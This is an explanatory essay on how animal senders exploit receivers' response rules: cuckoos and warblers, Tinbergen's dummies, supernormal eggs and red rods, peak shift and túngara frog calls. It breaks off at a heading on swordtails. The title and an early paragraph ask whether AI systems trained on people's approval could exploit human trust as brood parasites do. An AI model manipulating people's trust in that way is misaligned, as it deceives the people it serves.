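# Brood parasitism, sensory exploitation and supernormal stimuli: how senders exploit receivers, and whether AI could do the same to human trust

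## Signals, receivers and the rules receivers follow

In brood parasitism, an animal leaves its young for another animal to raise. The most familiar brood parasite in Europe is the common cuckoo. The female lays one egg in the nest of a much smaller bird, often a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' eggs or young out of the nest. The warblers then feed it insects for weeks, even after it has grown to several times their size.

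Reed warblers that raise a cuckoo lose their whole brood, so natural selection ought to favour any warbler that stops feeding the cuckoo chick, yet they go on feeding it. Much of the explanation is that the parents follow a rule, roughly "feed whatever gapes and calls in my nest". The cuckoo benefits from this rule, but it evolved for other reasons. In most nests the gaping chick is the warblers' own, and a parent that hesitated to feed it would raise fewer young.

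Many other animals exploit receivers in this way. Some spiders give off the scent of a female moth and eat the males that arrive. Some insects live inside ant colonies, where the workers feed them as if they were ant larvae. People also rely on cues, such as a confident manner, when deciding whom to trust, and developers now train AI systems partly on whether people like their answers. This raises the question of whether such systems could exploit human trust as a cuckoo exploits a warbler's care.

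### Signals and cues

A sender is the animal, person or system that produces a signal, and a receiver is the one that responds to it. A response rule maps what the receiver detects to what it does. A cue is any feature the receiver uses in its rule, whether or not the feature exists for that purpose. A signal is a cue that evolved, or that somebody made, to change what a receiver does. When a fly struggles in a web, for instance, the spider runs towards the vibration. The vibration is a cue but not a signal, because the fly's struggling did not evolve to attract spiders.

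Evolutionary biologists often use a stricter definition. In Scott-Phillips's wording, which appears in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, a signal affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the response evolved to be affected by it. A shove is not a signal, even though it moves another animal, because the other animal did not evolve to respond to shoves. The definition does not require a signal to be true or to carry information.

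Deceptive signals fit the third condition awkwardly. Warblers evolved to sit on eggs because of their own eggs, and cuckoos exploit that habit. The looser sense is more useful here because it includes the markings on a cuckoo's egg as signals, since they evolved through their effect on the host.

### Tinbergen's dummies

The idea that animals act on a handful of features comes from ethology, the branch of biology that Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen developed in the 1930s by closely observing animals. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, held that innate behaviour always responds to only a few parts of a situation, even when the animal's sense organs detect the rest. He called these parts sign stimuli. Many birds, for example, flee from a passing cardboard shape if it has a short neck, as a bird of prey does, whatever its wings,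 tail or colour. A pike will go after a shiny, silvery object pulled through the water.

Because different reactions in the same animal depend on different sign stimuli, Tinbergen inferred that each reaction has its own mechanism in the nervous system, which he called the innate releasing mechanism. One can picture it as a filter that lets through the few stimuli that trigger the behaviour. A behaviour that follows a stereotyped sequence is called a fixed action pattern. In the standard example, a greylag goose rolls a stray egg back to the nest with its bill. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, the goose keeps drawing its head back as though the egg were still there.

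Most of Tinbergen's own evidence came from the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose male develops a red throat and belly in spring, defends a territory and builds a nest in it. He and his colleagues made two series of models, one red underneath and the other silvery, like females and like males outside the breeding season. Each series included dead sticklebacks and cruder shapes.

The team put the models into more than 20 occupied territories, one at a time and in irregular order. The owners attacked red models much more intensely than silvery ones. In a second experiment, the team replaced the owner with a model. Neighbouring males normally move in as soon as an owner disappears. A red model delayed them appreciably, but a silvery one had almost no effect. Females followed only the red models. Shape mattered little, and a crude lump with a red underside was more effective than a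 lifelike fish without one.

Posture and body shape mattered as well as colour. A male stickleback threatens by standing almost vertically with his head down, and a model held in that posture had a stronger effect whether or not it was red. The same model could make a male fight when held head down and lead the way to his nest when held head up. Courtship also depended on a swollen belly, which marks a female full of eggs. Males courted a very simple dummy with a swollen belly but took little notice of a real dead stickleback without one. Tinbergen's team overfed some live males until other males courted them.

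His summary of these trials gives no counts, and the evidence that the reactions are innate comes from one male that grew up alone and responded to the models in the usual way. The pattern recurs in other species, though. David Lack found that territorial robins attack a bare tuft of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast is brown.

Lorenz used the word "releaser" for a structure or movement whose only function is to send sign stimuli to members of the same species. The distinction between releasers and other sources of sign stimuli is close to the modern one between signals and cues. The stickleback's red belly is a releaser. A hawk's short neck is a sign stimulus for the birds that flee from it, but it is not a releaser, because hawks gain nothing by alarming them.

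### How fixed the patterns are

Tinbergen's review already contained some evidence that the rules receivers follow are not rigid. Male budgerigars tell the sexes apart by the colour of the cere, the bare skin above the bill, and will attack an unfamiliar female if an experimenter has painted her cere blue. They do not attack their own mates when painted this way, because they recognise them by voice. In one species of cichlid fish, experience made the males' rule for courtship more demanding. A male reared alone would court a silvery ball, whereas males with ordinary experience never courted any model, however accurate.

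*Three-spined sticklebacks recognize familiar individuals by facial recognition* (Sogawa, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) challenges the earlier stickleback result. The researchers kept ten males and ten females in adjoining tanks, each next to a neighbour of the same sex. Males spent about 290 of 300 seconds trying to bite their neighbour through the glass on the first day, but under 80 seconds from the second day on. The researchers then showed the fish photographs combining the face of a neighbour or a stranger with the body of either. How much the fish attacked depended on the face. A stranger's face on a neighbour's body drew about as much aggression as a stranger's face on a stranger's body, and the size of the red area made no measurable difference.

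This is good evidence that sticklebacks treat neighbours and strangers differently, so they cannot be following only the rule "attack anything red". It is weaker evidence that red has no effect, because ten males is a small sample for detecting a modest effect of colour, and the photographs had no smell and did not move. Sogawa and colleagues also leave open whether a red belly intimidates rivals, which is what Tinbergen's experiment with the missing owners tested. Part of the disagreement may arise because individuals and populations vary in how they respond to dummies, as *Carotenoids‐based reddish pelvic spines in nonreproducing female and male sticklebacks (Gasterosteus aculeatus)* notes, citing earlier stickleback work.

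Ronacher (2019) writes in *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns* that researchers who worked on vertebrates lost enthusiasm for both concepts, probably because they found it hard to separate innate from learned components. *Rescheduling Behavioral Subunits of a Fixed Action Pattern by Genetic Manipulation* attributes the disuse of the term "fixed action pattern" to the plasticity of innate behaviour, but keeps the term for the sequence by which an insect sheds its old skin.

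The original scheme holds up rather well in insects. Young grasshoppers in temperate climates never meet their parents' generation, so they cannot learn its songs. Johann Regen showed in 1913 that song alone can attract female crickets, which responded to a male singing over a telephone line. Ronacher describes how Berthold Hedwig later found neurons in grasshoppers that run down from the brain and start the leg movements of singing. These neurons fire steadily, and a separate network in the thorax produces the rhythm. The trigger and the action are physically distinct, much as Lorenz and Tinbergen had supposed, although sensory feedback can still adjust the movement.

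Only a looser claim holds for most vertebrates. They give a few cues far more weight than others, and those cues vary with the task, the season and what the animal has learned.

### Why simple rules pay

An animal rarely has the time or information to examine something fully before acting. Rubin and Kawahara (2023), in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, point to the trade-off between speed and accuracy. A receiver in a noisy environment has to act on partial evidence, so it does best to use the cues that remain reliable. They cite an experiment in which blue tits learned which artificial prey carried a reward. The birds relied heavily on colour and much less on shape or pattern, possibly because shape and pattern change with distance and viewing angle.

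A little arithmetic shows how much cheating such a rule can bear. Let *p* be the share of occasions on which the cue is false, *b* what the receiver gains by responding to a true one, and *c* what it loses by responding to a false one. Responding beats ignoring the cue as long as

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c*.

If responding to a fake cue does as much harm as responding to a true one does good, the rule benefits the receiver on average as long as fewer than half of the cues are fake. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the rule still helps as long as fewer than one in ten are fake. Cheats can therefore exploit receivers in every generation, and the receivers can still do better with the rule than without it.

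No bird would do well by refusing to feed chicks at all, so the realistic alternative to a feeding rule is usually a stricter version of it. But checking takes time, and a parent that checks will sometimes turn away its own young. Where fakes are rare, a stricter rule can therefore do more harm than good.

This leaves room for exploitation in two ways. The receiver ignores most features, so a sender needs to reproduce only the few that trigger a response. The rule also needs to benefit the receiver only on average, so it persists as long as the gains from responding to true cues outweigh the losses from responding to false ones. This limits cheating, because receivers that respond less readily or look more closely gain a greater advantage as *p* rises.

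### Mimicry, exaggeration and traps

Receivers respond more strongly to some fakes than to others, and an experimenter can measure this by presenting the fake and the natural object together or in turn. If the fake draws the same response as the real object, it works as mimicry, meaning that the receiver mistakes one for the other. For example, the cuckoo finch, an African brood parasite, lays an egg that resembles that of its host, the tawny-flanked prinia (University of Cambridge, 2017, summarizing Gabriel Jamie's classification of mimicry). The prinia incubates the egg as its own.

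A supernormal stimulus is a fake that draws a stronger response than the natural object does. The usual example is gulls that prefer an oversized model egg to their own. The fake does not need to look exactly like the natural object, and an exact likeness may even weaken the effect.

In a sensory trap, the sender triggers behaviour that evolved for one purpose and uses it for another. Bolas spiders, which hunt with a sticky ball on a thread, attract male moths looking for a mate by releasing a blend of chemicals close to the sex scent of certain female moths. According to Rubin and Kawahara, about 90% of the moths they catch are males of the species whose scent they are copying, and the spiders change the blend during the night to suit different species.

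One case can combine these categories. The bolas spider's scent is a trap because of how the spider uses the moth's response, and it is also mimicry if the moth takes it for a female's scent. If an artificial blend drew more males than a real female does, it would be a supernormal stimulus as well. *Mimicry for all modalities* (2016) likewise uses what the receiver perceives to distinguish mimicry from the exploitation of a perceptual preference, in which the receiver need not mistake the signal for something else.

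People are poor judges of whether a mimic will fool its receiver. Many hoverflies look only roughly like wasps, yet predators avoid them. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* describes how biologists moved from assuming that selection would perfect a resemblance to accepting that it need only be good enough to fool the receiver. But a receiver that loses by being fooled should evolve to discriminate better. Part of the reason it hasn't may be that its rule never included the features that look wrong to a person.

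### Brood parasites and arms races

Brood parasites differ in how much they harm their hosts. A common cuckoo chick throws out the host's eggs or young, so the host loses its whole brood. The great spotted cuckoo, which in Europe mostly uses magpies, and the brown-headed cowbird of North America, which uses many kinds of songbird, usually grow up beside the host's young, so their hosts may still raise some chicks of their own. In the arithmetic above, *c* is smaller for these hosts, and parasitism must be more common before a choosier rule benefits them. Social parasites of ants exploit a whole colony at once. Ants recognise one another mainly by the chemicals on their bodies, so a beetle that looks nothing like an ant can pass as one if it carries the right scent.

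Parasites and hosts can drive each other's evolution in what biologists call an arms race, where each side's improvement selects for a counter-improvement in the other. If some hosts reject odd-looking eggs, parasites whose eggs match better leave more young. Once those parasites are common, hosts that notice smaller differences do better. Neither side has to win, and the race can be at different stages in different places or for different traits.

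Female cuckoos make a bubbling call, and the prevailing hypothesis is that it mimics a predator. *Red-backed Shrikes (Lanius collurio) resist acoustic mimicry by the Common Cuckoo* compared how shrikes, which are cuckoo hosts, responded to that call and to a sparrowhawk's. The shrikes responded to the two calls in markedly different ways, and defended themselves in the breeding season but not on migration. So the call does not seem to fool this host. It is less clear whether shrikes evolved the ability to distinguish the calls because of cuckoos, since a bird that hears both every summer could also learn to tell them apart.

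## Supernormal stimuli: why an exaggerated fake can beat the real thing

The best-known supernormal stimuli are artificial eggs. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Tinbergen described offering an oystercatcher, a shorebird, its own egg, a herring gull's egg and a giant model egg. The bird tried to sit on the giant one, although it was far too big to cover. Oystercatchers also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their usual three.

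A test with three eggs cannot show how the preference changes as eggs get larger, but Gerard Baerends and Rudolf Drent published a more thorough study of herring gulls in 1982. A gull that finds an egg on the rim of its nest rolls it back in, so the researchers put two dummy eggs on the rim and recorded which the gull retrieved first. The dummies came in graded sizes and varied in colour and speckling. Gulls tend to favour one side of the nest, which could mask a preference for one of the eggs. The researchers used this habit to measure preference by working out how much larger an egg on the other side had to be before the gull chose it.

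The gulls preferred larger eggs, including dummies bigger than any egg a gull lays. They also preferred speckled eggs to plain ones, and green eggs to naturally brown ones. Tinbergen noted in his 1948 review that gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will incubate objects of many sizes and colours, as long as they are rounded.

### The red rod and the beer bottle

Newly hatched herring gulls peck at the red spot near the tip of the parent's yellow bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. Friedrich Goethe tested the spot in the 1930s with two stuffed heads, one in its natural colours and one with the spot painted out. According to Tinbergen, two chicks from a wild nest pecked 66 times at the head with the spot and 26 times at the head without it. Two chicks hatched in an incubator also preferred the spot.

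In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck published a longer series of tests with model heads, in which they changed one feature at a time. Models with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than lifelike ones. A thin red rod with three white rings near the tip was the most effective of all, though it looked nothing like a gull.

Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison in a closely related species. She tested 31 chicks from an incubator, most of them about a day old. Each chick saw three objects in random order: a card model of an adult's head in profile, a card model of the head from underneath, and a striped red rod 3 mm thick. In 30 seconds the chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times on average, the profile 17.1 times and the underside 16.2 times.

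The rod drew about 27% more pecks than the profile, a difference that is statistically clear but not enormous. Novelty cannot explain it, because these chicks had never seen a parent and all three objects were equally unfamiliar. But the profile was a card copy, and a living parent that moved its bill might have drawn more pecks than either the card or the rod.

People can also produce supernormal stimuli by accident. In Western Australia, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz (1983) saw male jewel beetles (*Julodimorpha bakewelli*) trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown, like the beetles, and had rows of small glass bumps that reflected light much as the beetles' pitted wing cases do. When the researchers laid more bottles on the ground, males soon arrived and stayed on them until someone pulled them off.

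This short field report covered a handful of beetles and did not test the bottles side by side with live females. It shows that males mistake bottles for females, which would make the bottles accidental mimics. It is a plausible guess that males prefer the bottles, since a bottle resembles a very large female.

The evidence is better for the silver-washed fritillary, an orange butterfly whose males recognise females partly by the flashing of their wings. Dietrich Magnus found in 1958 that males responded more strongly to a model whose pattern flashed faster than a real female's wings.

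### Why chicks peck at the rod

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the angle of view might explain the chicks' response to the rod. A chick crouching in the nest may first see its parent's bill from below, so that the bill looks narrow and the spot looks like a long red streak. If so, a model of the underside should do better than a profile, but in Ross-Smith's test it did not. The angle of view also doesn't explain the effect of the white stripes, which is large. Ross-Smith gave ten chicks a choice between two red strips of card side by side, one plain and one with three white stripes 2 mm wide. They pecked the striped one 14.2 times on average and the plain one 3.0 times.

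The rod may instead look like food. Parents feed newly hatched gulls many worms and small fish, and worms are thin, often reddish and ringed along their length. Michael Conover and D. E. Miller reported in 1981 that chicks gave peeping calls to realistic model heads but were nearly silent in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. They concluded that the chicks took the heads for parents and the rods for food. Ross-Smith found some support for this, because chicks also chose food items with the rod's stripes, colour or thinness.

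On this account, the rod would draw pecks that chicks normally aim at food, rather than acting as an exaggerated bill. Chicks' preference for it over a model head would then be weak evidence of how they recognise parents. Ross-Smith could not rule out another possibility, that the preference has no function and is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

### Peak shift

A by-product explanation must include a reason why an animal whose responses developed around one stimulus would respond more to another. Experimental psychologists found one such reason while studying how animals learn.

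An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus also responds to similar ones, but less the more they differ from the original. Plotting these responses gives a curve called a generalisation gradient. *Odour generalisation and detection dog training* describes this curve as typically symmetrical, with its peak at the rewarded stimulus. If the trainer adds a second stimulus that brings no reward, the peak moves away from the unrewarded stimulus, an effect called peak shift.

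The standard demonstration is a pigeon experiment that H. M. Hanson published in 1959. The birds earned food for pecking when a light had a wavelength of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, and earned nothing when the wavelength was slightly longer. In later tests they pecked most at about 540 nanometres, which is further from the unrewarded wavelength than 550 is.

*Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* explains this kind of result with two bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves, a positive one centred on the rewarded stimulus and a negative one centred on the stimulus the animal learned to avoid. The response to any new stimulus depends on both curves.

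Suppose, for example, that an animal gains by responding to objects of size 10 and loses by responding to objects of size 8. Let the positive curve have a height of 1 and the negative curve a height of 0.6, and let both have a standard deviation of 2. The net response to an object of size *x* is then

e^(−(*x* − 10)²/8) − 0.6 × e^(−(*x* − 8)²/8).

| Size | Positive response | Negative response | Net response |
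|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 10.7 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The net response is highest near 10.7, a size for which the animal has never had a reward. The positive curve is almost flat near its own peak, so moving from 10 to 10.7 costs only 0.06. Over the same distance the negative response falls by 0.12. The best point lies where these two effects balance, which is where

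*x* − 10 = 0.6 × (*x* − 8) × e^(−(*x* − 9)/2).

At 10.7, the left side is 0.70 and the right side is 0.69. Any object between 10 and about 11.4 draws a stronger response than the rewarded one.

The peak shifts further when the bad stimulus is closer to the good one. If the negative curve centres on 4 instead of 8, the peak moves only to about 10.04. An animal that only has to tell eggs from boulders should therefore show almost no shift, while one that has to tell good eggs from slightly smaller bad ones should show more.

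Subtracting one curve from the other predicts the peak's position better than its height. In the example, learning to avoid size 8 lowers the strongest response from 1.00 to 0.70. But pigeons often peck more vigorously after this kind of training, an effect psychologists call behavioural contrast.

The shift can also be faint. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bumblebees learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one. They then visited a new stimulus, on the side of the rewarded one away from the unrewarded one, about as often as they visited the rewarded one. This flattened the top of the response curve, which is only weak evidence that the peak moved.

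Ross-Smith's gull chicks had no training, so learned peak shift cannot explain their response to the rod, but evolution might produce the same pattern. If animals that responded to a wrong stimulus resembling the right one left fewer young, selection would favor an inherited aversion to it, and the strongest response would shift away from it, as it does in training. Biologists have usually called the inherited preference supernormal and the learned one peak shift, but Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist argue that the two are essentially the same phenomenon. Explaining the response to the rod this way would still require identifying the wrong stimulus that gull chicks evolved to ignore, and there is no obvious candidate.

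### What neural networks add

The two curves describe the outcome, and artificial neural networks offer one possible explanation of how the nervous system produces it. These networks are computer programs that pass input through weighted connections to an output. Training adjusts the weights until the output is right.

Suppose a network has a row of receptors, each of which responds most to one size and more weakly to neighbouring sizes. Training strengthens the connections from receptors that respond to an object of size 10 and weakens the connections from those that respond to size 8. A receptor tuned to 9 responds equally to both, so the changes to its connection largely cancel out. A receptor tuned to 12 responds somewhat to 10 and hardly at all to 8, so its connection grows stronger. An object of size 11 then excites more of the strengthened connections and fewer of the weakened ones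 than an object of size 10 does, so the network can respond to it more strongly. This preference comes from the overlap between receptors, without a separate rule favouring larger objects.

In 1993 Enquist and Anthony Arak used a small network with a simulated retina to study how females might recognise males. They altered the weights at random and kept the versions that best distinguished pictures of long-tailed birds from other pictures. Some of these networks responded more strongly to new pictures with exaggerated features than to any picture in the training set. When the researchers let the pictures evolve too, exaggerated signals spread, even though a preference for them brought no benefit. Ghirlanda and Enquist later gave the networks more realistic receptors and reproduced the gradients and peak shifts that psychologists had measured in animals.

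Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford replied in 1995 that such networks were too simple to represent how animals recognise signals. The objection is reasonable, because a network with a few dozen inputs has been trained on only a few pictures, and that training does not determine how it should respond to very different ones. Some of its preferences may therefore be accidents of a small program. A real bird meets thousands of objects, sees them from several angles and can learn from its mistakes.

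Peak shift in live animals suggests that the displacement is not an artefact of small networks. However, the networks cannot be used to predict the preferences of a particular species. A gull's recognition system probably has hidden preferences, but the networks do not show whether these concern size, colour or speckling.

### Preferences with no upper limit

Peak shift alone does not explain why the oystercatcher chose an egg far outside the natural range. In the worked example, an object of size 14 draws a response of only 0.13.

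Part of the explanation is that selection acts only on choices that animals face. A gull deciding what to roll into its nest may come across pebbles, broken shells and undersized eggs, so it does well to prefer the larger of two objects. It never comes across an egg twice the normal size. A gull that always prefers the bigger egg therefore makes the same choices in natural nests, and raises the same number of young, as one that prefers bigger eggs only up to the normal maximum. Selection cannot favour the second rule, because the situation in which it would help never arises. Biologists call a preference open-ended if it keeps rising beyond the natural range.

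The second rule may also be harder for a nervous system to produce. In a 2003 review of a century of experiments, Ghirlanda and Enquist distinguished two kinds of change in a stimulus. A change in colour excites some receptors more and others less, and responses typically rise to a peak and then fall. A brighter light or a louder sound increases total excitation, and responses often keep rising. Size behaves partly like intensity, since a larger object covers more of the retina. *Endless forms of sexual selection* likewise lists an open-ended gradient as one possible result of learning to discriminate, along with peak shift and a milder change that makes the curve lopsided.

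The male fritillaries Magnus studied had a nearly open-ended preference for faster flashing. Their response kept rising with the flash rate until the flashes came too fast for a butterfly's eye to separate. No female can beat her wings that fast, so this preference had never harmed males.

This kind of preference is harmless only while the exaggerated stimulus is absent or rare. Beer bottles can make it harmful for the jewel beetle, because a male that spends his time on a bottle is not mating with a female. Selection could eventually favour males that can tell bottles from females, but that takes many generations, far longer than it takes people to litter a roadside.

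### Where exaggeration stops working

Many preferences peak and then decline within an easily tested range. Ross-Smith gave 54 gull chicks striped red rods of seven thicknesses. Half the chicks saw the rods in ascending order and half in descending order. The thinnest rod (1 mm) drew 13.3 pecks in 30 seconds. The 3 mm and 4.5 mm rods each drew 18.6, and the number then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm. Stripe width had a similar optimum. The chicks generally preferred stripes of 2 or 3 mm to narrower ones, and the less active chicks also preferred 3 mm to 6 mm.

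Exaggerating one feature may not make up for the absence of another. The plain red strip was as long, thin and red as the striped one beside it, but the chicks mostly passed it over. Earlier studies of gull chicks, however, found that the effects of separate features roughly add up, a pattern ethologists call heterogeneous summation. Under that rule, a very strong feature can compensate for a missing one.

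Other responses need a particular combination of cues. The male grayling butterfly courts with an elaborate bowing display, and at its climax he brings the female's antennae into contact with scent organs on his wings. When Tinbergen and his colleagues removed these organs from some males, those males had great difficulty winning a mate, however intensively they courted.

Experience also changes what animals respond to. In Ross-Smith's tests of chicks that had spent time in the nest, flat card models attracted the youngest chicks most. Heavier and presumably older chicks pecked more at solid models and real heads, probably because they had begun to learn what their parents looked like. A supernormal stimulus may therefore work best on a receiver that has seen few examples of the real thing.

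Finally, responses fade with repetition. Ross-Smith's chicks pecked significantly less at whichever object they saw third than at the first. Fatigue may explain some of this, but animals also habituate, meaning they gradually stop responding to a repeated, harmless stimulus. Habituation turned out to matter for two of Tinbergen's most famous claims.

### Tinbergen's data re-examined

When Tinbergen moved from Leiden to Oxford in the late 1940s, he left behind some of his original data sheets and cardboard gull heads. Machteld (2013), a biologist whose doctoral adviser was Carel ten Cate, recounts that ten Cate acquired this material and noticed discrepancies between the data sheets and the published figures.

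The earliest gull experiment used yellow-billed models with patches of various colours and positions. The chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, though textbooks cite the experiment as proof that they prefer red. Tinbergen later blamed his procedure, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted the figures to correct for this. Over the years his accounts moved further from what he had done, until he was describing an experiment he had never carried out, in which every model appeared equally often.

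In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) first repeated Tinbergen's procedure with replicas of his models, showing the one with the red patch more often than the rest. As in Tinbergen's data, red was not the favourite. They then showed all the models equally often, and red moved to the top while the others kept their ranking. In the first version, the chicks had seen the red-patched model so often that their interest in it fell more than their interest in the others.

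So Tinbergen was right about both the preference and the flaw in his method. But he had corrected the data towards the answer he expected, and for sixty years readers could not know that the correction was sound. The replication concerns the spot on an otherwise ordinary head, so evidence for the more famous red rod has to come from separate tests such as Ross-Smith's.

The hawk silhouette finding has held up less well. In 1937, Tinbergen and Lorenz tested young birds by moving cardboard shapes overhead. One shape had a long projection at one end and a short one at the other, so it looked like a short-necked hawk when moved one way and a long-necked goose when moved the other. Tinbergen drew on these tests for his claim about short necks. Lorenz, reporting on the same work, thought that shape mattered only to the turkeys and that the other species reacted to any object moving slowly enough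 for its size.

Later researchers could not reproduce Tinbergen's result with domestic chickens in 1955 or with ducklings in 1960. Wolfgang Schleidt then tested geese, ducks and turkeys, and found that shapes of every kind alarmed them, but less so as the trials went on. Experiments with five turkeys he had raised in a windowless room also pointed to habituation. He proposed that birds fear most things that fly over them but stop reacting to the common ones. Young birds see geese overhead much more often than hawks, so they still flee from hawks without having inherited any picture of one.

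Schleidt's explanation accounts for most of the results, though perhaps not all. In 1980 Helmut Mueller and Patricia Parker found that the heart rates of inexperienced mallard ducklings varied more when a hawk shape passed over than when a goose shape did. Elizabeth Moore and Mueller found the same in chicks two years later, although the chicks showed no obvious outward sign of fear. Young birds may therefore inherit some sensitivity to the hawk shape, but it is much weaker than the automatic escape response Tinbergen described.

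## Sensory exploitation and sensory traps

No female fritillary can flash her wings as fast as males would prefer. But a sender that can produce even a weak version of a preferred stimulus should draw more responses than its rivals, and selection should strengthen the signal over generations. The receiver-bias hypothesis holds that many courtship signals began this way, evolving to fit preferences that receivers already had for unrelated reasons.

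Older explanations of showy male traits do not require the female preference to exist before the trait. In R. A. Fisher's account, the offspring of a choosy female tend to inherit both her preference and their father's trait, so the two spread together. In the "good genes" account, females evolve a preference because the trait indicates that a male will father healthy young. Michael Ryan, who coined the term "sensory exploitation" in 1990, thinks the good genes account explains less than biologists once hoped. In *Sexual Selection and the Animal's Mating Mind* (2023), he accepts that females sometimes choose good genes but notes that estimates of the effect in nature are fairly small.

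### How the models differ

In 1998, John Endler and Alexandra Basolo classified the overlapping names then in use for the hypothesis. Their broadest category, pre-existing bias, covers any tendency in the senses or the brain that favours a trait before the trait exists. The tendency might have evolved for finding food or judging an earlier courtship signal, or arisen by chance. Hidden preferences in neural networks are one possible source of such a bias.

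Endler and Basolo use "sensory exploitation" narrowly, for changes in males' signals that stimulate females' senses more strongly. They reserve "sensory trap" for signals that draw on a response from outside courtship, such as catching prey or hiding. Many biologists use "sensory exploitation" more loosely, for any signal that evolved to fit a bias that receivers already had.

Researchers can test for sensory exploitation in the narrow sense by measuring which sounds or colours excite the sense organ most. To test for a sensory trap, they have to identify the other behaviour and show that the signal triggers it.

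Basolo proposed four criteria for showing that a male trait evolved through a pre-existing bias:

1. The species has both the trait and a preference for it, and females use the trait in choosing mates.
2. The species' ancestors lacked the trait or had only a primitive form of it.
3. The ancestors already had the preference.
4. A bias in the sensory system or brain accurately and specifically predicts the direction of the preference.

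Researchers can't test the preferences of extinct ancestors, so they test living relatives. As Tarano and Ryan (2002) explain, a preference that evolved before a trait should also appear in related species that lack the trait. If it does, the simplest explanation is usually that the species inherited the preference from a common ancestor. But relatives can lose a trait their ancestors had, and two species can evolve the same preference separately, so the conclusion depends on which species the researchers test and how they draw the family tree.

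### The túngara frog's whine and chuck

Male túngara frogs gather at night in Central and northern South America and call to attract females. Each call starts with a whine, which falls from about 900 to 400 hertz in 0.4 seconds. The male may then add up to seven chucks, which are bursts of about 0.03 seconds that contain many higher frequencies. The whine alone is enough to attract a female, but according to Ryan, adding one chuck makes the call about five times as attractive.

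All males can produce chucks, but do so only when competing vocally with other males. Chucks are dangerous because a frog-eating bat finds its prey by the call and, like female frogs, is about five times more attracted to calls with chucks.

In a frog's inner ear, the amphibian papilla responds to low frequencies and the basilar papilla to high ones. The whine mainly stimulates the amphibian papilla, and the chuck mainly stimulates the basilar papilla. In 1990 Ryan, James Fox, Walter Wilczynski and Stanley Rand reported that the female's basilar papilla is most sensitive to frequencies somewhat lower than those of the average chuck. Larger males produce lower chucks, which match the ear better, and this could explain why females prefer them.

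The team then compared the túngara frog with *Engystomops coloradorum*, a related species from Ecuador whose males never chuck. In an interview with Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990*, Ryan said that he had avoided the closest relative because some of its populations were reported to make complex calls, which would have made the evolutionary history harder to infer. The basilar papilla had the same tuning in both species. The researchers concluded that the tuning was older than the chuck, so the chuck could not have shaped it.

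The tuning of a female's ear does not show how she will respond to a chuck, so in 1993 Ryan and Rand tested female *E. coloradorum* by adding three túngara chucks to the calls of males of their species. The females preferred the altered calls, although their own males never make chucks. The frogs became one of the most widely cited examples of sensory exploitation.

### Ron's reanalysis

In *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, Ron (2008) repeated the test with one chuck instead of three. He put wild-caught females of three species whose males don't make chucks in a dark chamber, midway between two speakers. One played a male call from the female's own species, and the other played the same call with a túngara chuck at the end.

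Eleven of 20 *E. coloradorum* females chose the call with the chuck, which is close to chance. In a second species, *E. randi*, only 5 of 19 did, so the chuck seems to have put females off. In a third, then unnamed species, 6 of 19 did. Ron combined these results with earlier ones, for a total of eight species or local populations. Females clearly preferred the chuck in two of them, the two whose males produce it.

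He then reconstructed the ancestors from a DNA-based family tree. The common ancestor of the whole genus appeared to have had neither the chuck nor the preference for it, and both seemed to have arisen more than once within a single branch. Fisher's and the good-genes accounts both predict that trait and preference will appear together like this.

Ron suspects that the extra chucks in the 1993 test made the difference. One chuck raises the energy of an *E. coloradorum* call by 29%, while three nearly double it. Frogs tend to prefer more energetic calls, so the females may have been responding to the added energy rather than to the chuck itself. Ron also found that calls without chucks often contain plenty of high-frequency sound. About 38% of the energy in an *E. coloradorum* call is high enough to stimulate the basilar papilla, compared with 13% in the chuck-bearing call of one Amazonian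 population. The fact that chucks excite this second part of the ear therefore does not fully explain why females like them.

Ron's evidence also has gaps. If 70% of females really preferred the chuck, a test with 20 females would miss the preference more than half the time. In two Amazonian populations without chucks, 15 of 22 and 11 of 18 females chose the call with the chuck. Ron counted both populations as having no preference in his main analysis because neither result was statistically significant. He also had preference data for only about half the species in the genus. When he filled in the missing data at random, he could no longer tell from the reconstruction whether the common ancestor had the preference.

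Ron accepts that sensory exploitation could have happened later, within the branch that includes the túngara frog. Using one of his two methods, he estimates that about 81% of females in that branch's ancestral species would have chosen the chuck. If males of that species did not yet produce chucks, the preference still came before the chuck, though much more recently than Ryan and Rand proposed.

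Some evidence against the older history comes from Ryan's own work. Tarano and Ryan tested *Physalaemus enesefae*, a more distant relative from Venezuela, and found no existing preference for the túngara frog's chuck. Ryan nevertheless told Sridhar in a 2016 interview that the main findings of the 1990 paper still held. He cited his 2013 review with Molly Cummings, in which they found a couple of hundred studies supporting sensory bias and related ideas. Support from other species makes the mechanism more believable, but it cannot show what these frogs' ancestors preferred.

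The original measurements of the ear have held up better than the behavioural claim. Ron lists the basilar papilla's best frequency as about 2,130 hertz in the túngara frog and 2,230 in *E. coloradorum*, a small difference given how much individual frogs vary. Shared tuning could still explain why females prefer low chucks to high ones, but it is much less certain that females liked chucks before any male made them.

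### Swordtails

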